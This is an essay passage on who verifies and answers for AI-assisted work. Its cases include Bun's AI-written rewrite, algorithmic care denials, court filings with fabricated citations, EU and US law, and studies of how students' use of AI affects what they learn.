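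The port covered 535,496 lines of code. At 300 lines an hour for 40 hours a week, one engineer would need about 45 weeks to read them. Sumner had been promising since 9 May to write about the rewrite and did so on 8 July, and Willison (2026) notes that this wait was significantly longer than the rewrite itself. No one person could have read the code carefully in the time the rewrite took, let alone understood it as its author would.

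Sumner instead watched how the AI worked and tested what the program did, without reading most of its code. Willison describes trial runs, workflows that coordinated the AI agents, and adversarial review, in which some agents looked for faults in what others had produced. Sumner put his effort into designing these procedures.

Testing is the strongest argument against the idea that human attention has to limit verification. A program can be too large and interconnected for a person to check by reading, but thousands of separate tests can still check its behaviour. A person can read a test in a minute and run it on any version of the code. So verification can be divisible even when the work isn't, and people can take part by deciding what the program has to do. Testing suits a port especially well because the old program supplies the right answers. Given the same input, both versions should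 produce the same output.

For new software, someone has to decide what the right answers are. Tests cover only the situations their author thought of, and an AI that misunderstood the request may write code and tests that share the misunderstanding. AI reviewers can also share blind spots. If two of them each catch 80% of faults independently, together they catch 96%. If they are copies of one model and miss the same faults, they still catch only 80%. Automated checks then produce a record of thorough review without reducing the risk much.

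Passing every test also doesn't give anyone the understanding they would have gained from writing or reading the code. The owners may then depend on the AI to maintain what it wrote, and the AI may not always be available. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner, Fable was unavailable because of US export controls.

Tests are harder to find outside software. An automated tool can confirm that every case in a legal opinion exists and that every quotation matches its source, which frees the lawyer from the dullest part of the review. But no one can run an opinion to see whether it works, so she has to go through it to judge whether the argument holds as a whole.

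## Who answers for work with no separate human part

If a legal opinion turns out to be wrong, the client will want someone to explain the mistake and correct it. When work is divisible, that person is usually easy to identify. If a clerk processed an invoice incorrectly, she can explain what happened, and her manager can change the procedure. If the AI system processed it, the manager can look at how the firm set the system up. Accountability follows the contribution because whoever did a part usually knew most about it and could have done it differently.

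An indivisible task may leave no separate human part to trace. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, imagine a bank where a loan officer and an AI system have together been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer insists she followed the workflow, the vendor argues its model only recommended outcomes, and the compliance unit can't find a single action that caused the harm. All of them may be right. Punishing the officer may leave the cause in place, but if the bank punishes nobody, nobody has much reason to look for it. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, trace some of this confusion to organisations assigning work without making clear who has authority over which decision.

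### Who owns a judgement

Many institutions ask whether someone used AI. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that knowing this doesn't settle who answers for the work. A person may write every sentence of a text while an AI system supplies its central angle and the criteria it applies. Or the system may write most of the text, following a plan the person had already formed. Ye calls this mixing of human and AI work *contribution dissolution*. Someone who typed every word of a document may therefore own less of it than someone who typed none.

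Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. One reviewer works out her objections alone and has an AI system polish the wording. Another submits objections that a model wrote and that he can't evaluate or defend. An AI-text detector might flag both reviews. If the second reviewer rewrote the objections in his own words, the detector might flag only the first review, even though she can answer for her objections and he can't answer for his.

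In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning offered a strict reviewing track that banned language models and a more permissive one that allowed help with comprehension and wording. The organisers later used hidden prompts to look for language model use on the strict track and rejected hundreds of submissions over suspected violations. This may be a sound way to enforce a ban, but as Ye points out, detecting a model doesn't show which parts of a review the reviewer delegated or whether they could have defended them.

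Ye instead proposes that institutions pick out the judgements that matter most and require a person to own each one. A person owns a judgement if she understands it, endorses it and takes responsibility for its consequences. In peer review, these judgements might include whether a paper says something new, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. A reviewer may use an objection raised by an AI system as long as she has assessed it independently and can defend it from her own reading of the paper.

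This suits indivisible tasks because nobody has to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. But two of the three conditions, endorsement and responsibility, are easy to meet without thinking. Anyone can endorse a judgement by ticking a box, and an institution can hold a person responsible for it whether or not she understands it. The approach therefore depends mostly on her understanding, which someone has to test, for instance by asking her questions she couldn't prepare for. That takes time and an examiner who knows the work.

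A person can also understand a judgement well enough to defend it without having been in a position to reject it. A lawyer might learn every step of an AI system's argument and still not know about an inconvenient letter that it omits. Asking her what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether she looked for it, would reveal more than asking her to defend it. Ye's paper is a short position paper with two illustrative cases and no data on whether such checkpoints reduce errors.

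Whether someone can answer for the work also depends on which judgement they are supposed to own. Jarred Sumner can answer for his decision to release the AI-written port of Bun and explain why he made it and which tests the port passed, but he probably couldn't explain most of the half a million lines of code. Whether the port has an owner depends on whether users need someone who understands the code or someone who can justify relying on it.

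People may not answer such questions honestly if the truth would lower their standing. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but often kept quiet about it because colleagues might see it as laziness or weak editing. An editor then can't tell whether a colleague used AI to tidy her sentences or to decide what the story was about. Ye recommends letting people disclose AI use without automatically losing credit, but treating the delegation of editorial judgement as a separate matter.

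### The moral crumple zone

When an organisation hasn't settled in advance who owns a judgement, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

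One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let water drain out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

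Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information in a room others had designed. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and regulators had paid too little attention to valve maintenance. Each of these groups had some control over what happened, but the early coverage focused on the operators.

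A partner who signs an AI-written opinion ten minutes before the deadline is in a similar position. She could refuse to sign, but someone else may have chosen the system, set the deadline and decided how many opinions she reviews in a week. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so her cases can't show how often people blame the nearest human, or whether they would do so without news coverage influencing them.

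### Who people hold responsible

The four online experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues address that question more directly. A total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The researchers randomly assigned them to read that the team was either a person and an AI system or two people. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility with sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on the person they were rating.

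| Team's mistake | Person rated | Rating when the teammate was an AI | Rating when the teammate was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first experiment) | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Participant | 56 | 45 |
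| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | An employee | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, participants put more responsibility on the person when the teammate was an AI system. They did so even when they imagined being that person, although people usually prefer to shift blame elsewhere. The severity of the mistake made no clear difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see an AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague because it works within instructions and limits that others set. The human then appears to be the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as having more autonomy when the teammate was an AI. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it, so it may not be the cause.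 Later experiments found no sign that the shift came from a threat to participants' self-worth or from seeing the AI as having less of a mind.

The design limits what the ratings can establish. Any responsibility that participants took off the AI went to the human, because the slider gave them no way to blame the vendor or the bank's managers, the kind of people Elish's argument is largely about. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half the responsibility, and their answers varied more than those of participants paired with a colleague. All the scenarios were imaginary and involved lending, and the paper acknowledges that people readily blame the machine in other settings.

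The experiments also measure something different from what happened at Three Mile Island. Feeling responsible for an error, being blamed for it and having been able to prevent it are three separate things. The loan officer might feel guilty and lose her job even though she couldn't have noticed the discrimination, because she sees one application at a time and the pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. A manager with access to all the data could have found the pattern but may feel no guilt.

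Feeling responsible could still help if it leads people to check more carefully, but Nyilasy and colleagues didn't measure whether it does. They describe the effect both as a positive side effect of AI and as a source of unfair blame. Which it is depends on whether the person had the control that others assume she had. If she didn't, that assumption could put her in a moral crumple zone.

### Measured against an algorithm's estimate

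A dispute over nursing-home care in the United States shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish that control. UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in its database and estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

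The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth judged its staff partly by how closely they followed these estimates. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, which the company later narrowed to 1%. Physician reviewers reportedly deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* adds that employees who didn't follow the estimates could lose their jobs.

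One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. The entry describes an overall target, so staff might have been able to offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one. Even so, an employee with the skill and formal authority to disagree would have had a strong reason not to.

STAT's articles, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces, describe the 2019 case of an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, for whom the algorithm estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The insurer was not UnitedHealth, which had not yet bought naviHealth.

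UnitedHealth Group disputes that the nH Predict algorithm decides anything. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. It says only physicians can deny care, after reviewing the patient's own records and without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, coordinators use the algorithm's estimate to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review a case, but the schedule remains their own clinical decision.

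Even if the company's account is right, the estimate could affect the outcome. If it leads a coordinator to review a patient on day 17 instead of day 25, the patient can lose her coverage eight days earlier. The physician who signs the denial may have judged the records independently, but he had no say in when the case reached him. A target for coordinators could also affect which cases they approve themselves and which they pass on, and neither effect can be seen from the name on the denial.

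Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law preempts most of their claims but not the two based on contract, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealth's insurance documents state that clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did.

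The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over much of the evidence needed to find out whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. This includes documents on whether the company designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gives the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. Neither order establishes that the algorithm replaced the physicians.

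The often-reported 90% error rate comes from the families' complaint. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That would be two appeals per 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 998. The low appeal rate does suggest that almost nobody asks a physician to defend a denial.

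Under Ye's test, a physician who signs a denial owns the decision if he can explain from the patient's records why she no longer needs daily skilled care, even if the algorithm prompted the review. A colleague who signs an identical denial but can only point to the estimate of 16.6 days doesn't own that decision.

### Signing a court filing

US federal courts use a simpler rule for documents that lawyers file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. She can't avoid this duty by relying on a colleague or a machine.

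In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawsuit over a fire allegedly caused by a hoverboard, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. One lawyer had used his firm's AI tool to add case law to his draft. The federal court in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, whose signatures were on the motion although they hadn't drafted it.

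The court didn't need to work out how much of the motion the AI wrote. The two colleagues contributed nothing to the text and still had to answer for it, because by signing it they told the court and the other side that they had made a reasonable inquiry. The rule is fair in this case because a lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case exists, so they could easily have prevented the error.

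The same reasoning is harder to apply to a flaw that runs through a whole argument. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who checked carefully and missed a well-hidden error might face no sanction. Courts then have to decide how much checking is reasonable when an AI system has written everything. If they expect a lawyer to repeat all of the research, using the system saves her little work.

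### Laws that depend on the size of the human part

Rule 11 applies no matter how a lawyer produced the document. Some other laws apply only if a person did little or nothing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing in the work.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by legislation and explicit consent. A lender might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

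In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by leaving the last step to a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA's score therefore fell under Article 22 even though the lender's employee took the last step.

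The ruling doesn't specify how strong the reliance has to be, and an employee's agreement with a score is, on its own, poor evidence that she relied on it. If the score is right 95% of the time, an employee who carefully assesses every application herself will also agree with it in most cases. To distinguish her from someone who just accepts the score, an investigator would need to look at cases where the score was wrong, or at whether the employee had opened the applicant's file.

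The EU AI Act requires more of the person. Providers must design high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring, recruitment and managing workers, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't list time among these requirements, although support could include it.

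These duties still apply when a person makes the final decision. But a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses may not count as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the decision. This exception could cover a tool that only improves the wording of something a person has already completed. A system on the list that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

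California's 2026 law on AI-only firing decisions also centers on the absence of a human decision. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, shows how a legislature might deal with a reviewer who only approves the output. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files. A reviewer who has to collect her own evidence is more likely to notice what the system left out than one who sees only its recommendation.

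### The case for strict responsibility

A law could make the signatory or the deployer *strictly* responsible, that is, responsible for every error however careful they were, without anyone having to measure the human part. A patient or borrower, who can't see how an organisation and its AI system divided the work, wouldn't have to prove who did what. The organisation would gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, since it would be responsible with or without one. Whoever chooses to use an AI system would also have to weigh the errors against the savings.

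Holding a person responsible works best when that person can find the errors. In the earlier example, the error rate was 1% and checking cost 5, so a penalty of 500 per failure was enough to make the reviewer check. She never paid the penalty because she found every error.

Suppose she sees only the finished text and so finds only a fifth of the errors. Checking then prevents an error in 0.2% of items, so it is worth her effort only if the penalty is at least 2,500. At that penalty, even if she checks every item, she still incurs an average of 20 per item for the 0.8% that contain errors she missed. The effort of checking brings her total burden to 25 per item, four fifths of which is for errors she couldn't have found. She may refuse the work or demand much higher pay, but if she can do neither, the law makes her a moral crumple zone.

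This objection to strict responsibility is stronger for an employee than for her employer. A care coordinator can't choose the algorithm, change the target or reduce her caseload, but her employer can do all three. It can also spread the cost of rare errors over many cases or insure against them. If the deployer had to pay for errors, and individuals were disciplined only for missing checks they could reasonably have made, more of the cost would fall on whoever controls the conditions of the work.

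It doesn't help as much when the signatory and the deployer are the same person. A lawyer who practises alone chooses her own tools and deadlines, but she can't inspect the model or negotiate much with its vendor. Strict responsibility would still give her a reason not to give the model work that she can't check. It could also make her pay for defects that only the vendor could fix, unless she can recover the cost from the vendor.

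## Schools and universities, where doing the task is the point

Teachers assign essays so that students learn by writing them. If an AI system writes the essay, it can be excellent while the student learns very little. By contrast, a client who receives a sound legal opinion has what she paid for, no matter who wrote it.

Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that up to 84% of US high school students were using AI for schoolwork by mid-2025. Much of this use may be harmless or helpful, such as asking a chatbot to explain a step in a proof. But a teacher who allows AI for finding sources and forbids it for the argument can't tell from a take-home essay whether the student followed that rule. The assignment is therefore indivisible for the teacher, even when the student can divide it.

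### Working or delegating

*Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) models a student who faces a series of tasks and either works on each one or gives it to an AI system. Working takes effort and builds skill, and delegating does neither. The student cares only about the task in front of him, while the teacher cares only about how much skill he has at the end.

Tasks differ in their *effort intensity*, *η*, a number between 0 and 1. A task with a high *η* mostly rewards applying a given method, such as using a rule to differentiate a list of polynomials. A task with a low *η* mostly rewards knowing which method to use, as in building an economic model. If a student with skill *s* makes an effort *x*, then (with ^ marking a power):

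output = *x*^*η* × *s*^(1 − *η*)

payoff = *π* × output − *x*²/2

His motivation, *π*, is how much he values output compared with the burden of effort. His best effort is *s* × (*πη*/*s*)^(1/(2 − *η*)), and his skill then grows by *r* times that effort. He delegates if *π* times the AI's output exceeds the payoff from his own best effort.

Suppose *π* and *r* are both 1, the AI's output is always 2, and a student starts with a skill of 5. The course has four exercises, each requiring a little more effort than the last.

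| Exercise | Effort intensity | Payoff from working, if he did all earlier exercises | Payoff from working, if he delegated the first | Payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.21 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2.16 | 1.57 | 2 |

A student who does the first exercise prefers to do all the others too, and his skill rises from 5 to about 9.7. If he has flu in the first week and lets the AI do exercise 1, his skill at exercise 2 is still 5 instead of 6, so working is worth only 1.93 to him and he delegates again. By exercise 4 he is even less inclined to work than he was at exercise 2, and he ends the course with his skill still at 5.

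A slightly better AI has the same effect on a healthy student. If its output were 2.15, he would delegate exercise 1 along with the rest of the course.

Missing one exercise does so much damage because the later exercises require the skill that the earlier ones build. If all four exercises had an effort intensity of 0.40, the student could miss the first and go back to work the following week.

### Choosing and ordering the tasks

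If AI were useless, the teacher would do best to start with effort-intensive tasks and move gradually to skill-intensive ones. A beginner has little skill, so he works hardest on tasks where effort matters most. As he gains skill, his effort becomes more productive, and the teacher can set tasks that reward skill.

Once students can delegate to an AI, the teacher has to make the early tasks more skill-intensive. For the student with a skill of 5, the best exercise without AI has an effort intensity of about 0.66, and his effort is 1.10. But that exercise is worth only 1.23 to him, so he would give it to an AI with an output of 2. To keep him working, the teacher has to lower the effort intensity to about 0.43, where his effort is 1.05. He then learns about 5% less than he would have from the original exercise without AI, but with AI available he would delegate the original and learn nothing.

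Davies proves that effort intensity in the best course with AI first rises and then falls. On the early tasks, the teacher demands as much effort as the student will tolerate, which leaves the student indifferent between doing the work and delegating it to AI. This leaves no margin for a week of illness, so a teacher who expects absences would do better to demand somewhat less.

Students who start with more skill or motivation gain more from such a course, and all of them gain less as the AI gets better at doing whole tasks. But if AI also makes a working student's effort more productive, better AI speeds up learning for highly skilled students and slows it down for less skilled ones, who are more tempted to delegate. In one of Davies's calculations, doubling the AI's quality lowers the skill a student gains over five tasks from 1.38 to 1.13, but raises it over twenty tasks from 6.20 to 7.01,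 because the longer course gives the student time to reach the skill level at which AI helps.

The practical advice is to ask students to choose and justify a method as well as apply it. This rests on the assumption that the AI's output is the same on every task. If an AI system does better on open-ended tasks than on routine ones, making a task more open-ended could push students to delegate it, as Davies acknowledges. If a student's skill is below the AI's output, no choice of effort intensity will make the student work, and more students fall into this group as AI improves. For these students, the teacher has to take the AI away, for example by setting the task in a room without computers.

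The model's predictions are too pessimistic for students who want to learn, since they would do the work themselves even when delegating gave a better result that day. In real classes, where one course has to suit everybody, the predictions may be too optimistic. Davies notes that a teacher in such a class might let the weakest students delegate so that she can set better tasks for the rest.

### When AI lowers the combined total

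A student who learns less might not matter if the AI made up the difference. Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, shows that it may not. In his model, problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. The AI can attempt problems up to difficulty *d* and gets each of them right with probability *p*. The student decides how far to learn, and can then solve every problem up to his own level, *a*. If he stops below the AI's limit, the share of problems that he and the AI can solve between them is:

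combined share = *a* + *p* × (*d* − *a*)

Suppose a student needs *a*²/1.8 units of effort to learn to solve a share *a* of 100 problems, starting with the easiest. Without AI, he learns until one more problem is no longer worth the effort, which happens at *a* = 0.9, or 90 problems. Now suppose he has an AI that can attempt the easiest 80 and gets 90% of them right. Learning to solve an easy problem now helps him only in the 10% of cases where the AI fails, so he stops after 9. He and the AI together can solve about 73 problems, compared with the 90 he would have learned to solve without AI.

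His choice is reasonable because, after subtracting the effort of learning, he is better off solving 73 problems than he was solving 90. A teacher or future employer who wanted the other 17 solved is worse off.

In Gao's terms, this student uses the AI as a *solver*, while a student who goes beyond the AI's limit uses it as a *helper*. If learning took less than a third as much effort, *a*²/6, the student in the example would learn to solve all 100 problems, because the AI can't do the hardest 20. Students therefore fall into two groups with a gap between them, and a small difference in how easily they learn can determine which group they join. Gao also allows for AI that makes learning easier, and if this effect is large enough, students learn more rather than less.

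The teacher can respond by making part of the grade depend on work done without AI. In the example, if half of the grade comes from such work, the student learns to solve about 50 problems. Once that share exceeds about three quarters, he goes back to learning 90.

Gao's own recommendation is milder because he wants to correct only students' overconfidence in AI. If the AI is right 72% of the time and students believe it is right 90% of the time, the teacher should allow AI in 80% of the graded work (72/90) and forbid it in the rest. If students judge the AI correctly, Gao would allow it everywhere because, he argues, they will have it for the rest of their lives. That policy would leave the student in the example at 9.

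### A tutor with and without guardrails

The best-known experiment on whether students learn less with AI took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students access to tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering 15% of the term's curriculum.

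In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they sat a short exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice. Some had only their books and notes. Some also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not answers.

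| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores roughly unchanged. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

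GPT Base gave a correct answer only 51% of the time when asked for one. Its logical errors, the most common kind, greatly lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, so any harm to learning probably didn't come from teaching students mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied answers without taking them in. If so, a current model that gets nearly all of these problems right would raise practice scores, but not necessarily exam scores.

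The comparison of the two tutors is less informative than it looks, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the right answers and in withholding them. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, adds that the experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still a novelty, and measured only short-term results.

### What later studies found

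Newer data from ordinary schoolwork support the same conclusion. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students, but didn't change among fifth-graders.

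On a college placement test that also runs on ALEKS, this difference appeared only when students worked unsupervised. Among supervised questions on earlier material that the platform had assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. If students used to get such a question right 60% of the time, they would now get it right about 53% of the time. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

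Few explanations other than AI use fit a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But the platform doesn't record whether a student used AI, and the supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers, with a margin of error that runs from a 2% to a 44% fall. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, and FutureEd notes that the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed.

*Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes similar results for more than 26,000 Chinese high school students. According to The Decoder, their homework scores rose by 18% within six months of first using AI, and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear, so a short experiment would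 miss it. The estimates rely on students' own reports of when they started using AI, and assume that without it their results would have followed the same trend as those of classmates who hadn't started.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the sessions could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. On a test immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher. They took both tests without AI.

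The time students spent on the work helps reconcile these results. The Chinese students finished their homework sooner and could do something else. The Middlebury students sat in a supervised room with the test still to come, and those with and without AI spent about as long on the task. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes designed the experiment to measure what students learn in a given amount of time, so it doesn't show what happens when they can leave early.

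What students ask the AI to do also matters. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify 61% of AI users as working with the AI, mainly to get explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. The second group's essays earned higher ratings in the first session than those of students without AI, but not a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. This comparison is only suggestive, because that group probably had fewer than ten members and students chose how to use the AI.

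Huntington-Klein (2026), in *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, found no meaningful effect on test scores in either direction. He identified places with heavy educational use by how much ChatGPT activity dropped during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024, then compared average test scores. Those averages might hide opposite effects if some students score lower because they use ChatGPT to avoid work and others score higher because it gives them useful explanations.

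Tutors that make students do the work have had better results than GPT Base. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in mathematics practice that required three correct answers in a row. After a mistake, students with AI help needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer, although they spent longer on each question. Their scores on a later test rose, but the gain was only marginally significant and was mostly on material they had practised.

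### Detecting AI text

If the finished piece no longer shows how much a student has learned, a teacher may hope that software can show who wrote it. The Chinese results show why teachers need some such check. High homework scores used to predict good exam results and now tend to go with worse ones, according to The Economist's account, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026).

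AI detectors can work well enough for research. In the Middlebury experiment, access to AI raised the share of text that a detector flagged by 22 percentage points, and the difference disappeared in the essays that students wrote without AI. An average over many essays can be informative even if the detector is wrong about some of them, but an accusation concerns one student's essay, and the detector may be wrong about that one.

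Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If AI wrote 100 of the essays, the detector flags 80 of them and 18 honest ones, so nearly one flag in five is false. If AI wrote only 20, the detector flags 16 of them and about 20 honest ones, so most flags are false. A student who writes 30 essays without AI during a degree would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a student whose style resembles AI text may be flagged repeatedly.

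Detection errors can also affect some groups more than others. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do much better, but a teacher rarely knows the error rate for her own students.

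A false accusation of AI use is hard to disprove because a detector gives only a score, whereas in a plagiarism case anyone can compare the student's text with the original. An honest student may fail a course, or at least worry for months, as a result. Dishonest students can adapt, and Gao notes that students are learning to prompt for more human-sounding text. Gao also notes that institutions find it difficult to prove AI use well enough to discipline anyone.

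Even an accurate detector of AI-written text couldn't show what the student contributed, because the wording of an essay, like that of a peer review, is poor evidence of who did the thinking.

### Supervised exams, oral defences and drafts

The surest way to find out what a student can do alone is to watch them do it. In the ALEKS data, the signs of AI use disappear when students are supervised, so supervision seems to work, at least in that sense. But exams suit some work better than others. Nobody can research and revise a dissertation in two hours, and a student who writes well under pressure may not write the best dissertation.

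A supervised exam also measures learning but doesn't necessarily cause it. The Chinese students knew they would sit closed-book exams and still had AI do their homework. Gao's student looks ahead to the exam and learns more when it counts for more. Davies's student doesn't look ahead, so a distant exam wouldn't change how he does this week's exercise. For students like him, frequent small tests in class should work better than one large test at the end.

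An oral defence keeps the take-home essay and adds a conversation about it. The teacher might ask why the student left out an obvious objection, or what he would change if one of his sources turned out to be wrong. This tests whether he understands the essay, but not whether he wrote it, since he could study an AI-written essay until he could defend every line. That may be good enough if the teacher wanted him to know the subject, but not if she wanted him to practise building an argument. Oral questions also favour confident speakers, and a shy student may seem not to know his own work.

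A document's version history gives evidence of how it was written, such as whether an argument took shape over two weeks or appeared all at once. It can help an honest student answer an accusation, but a dishonest one can fake it by typing out an AI's text slowly or asking the AI for rough early drafts. Chat logs are another record. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a conceptual paper on primary mathematics, recommends that teachers review pupils' conversations with chatbots to judge the quality of their thinking. Reviewing these conversations probably works better for teaching than for catching cheating, because a student can hide some of them by using a second account.

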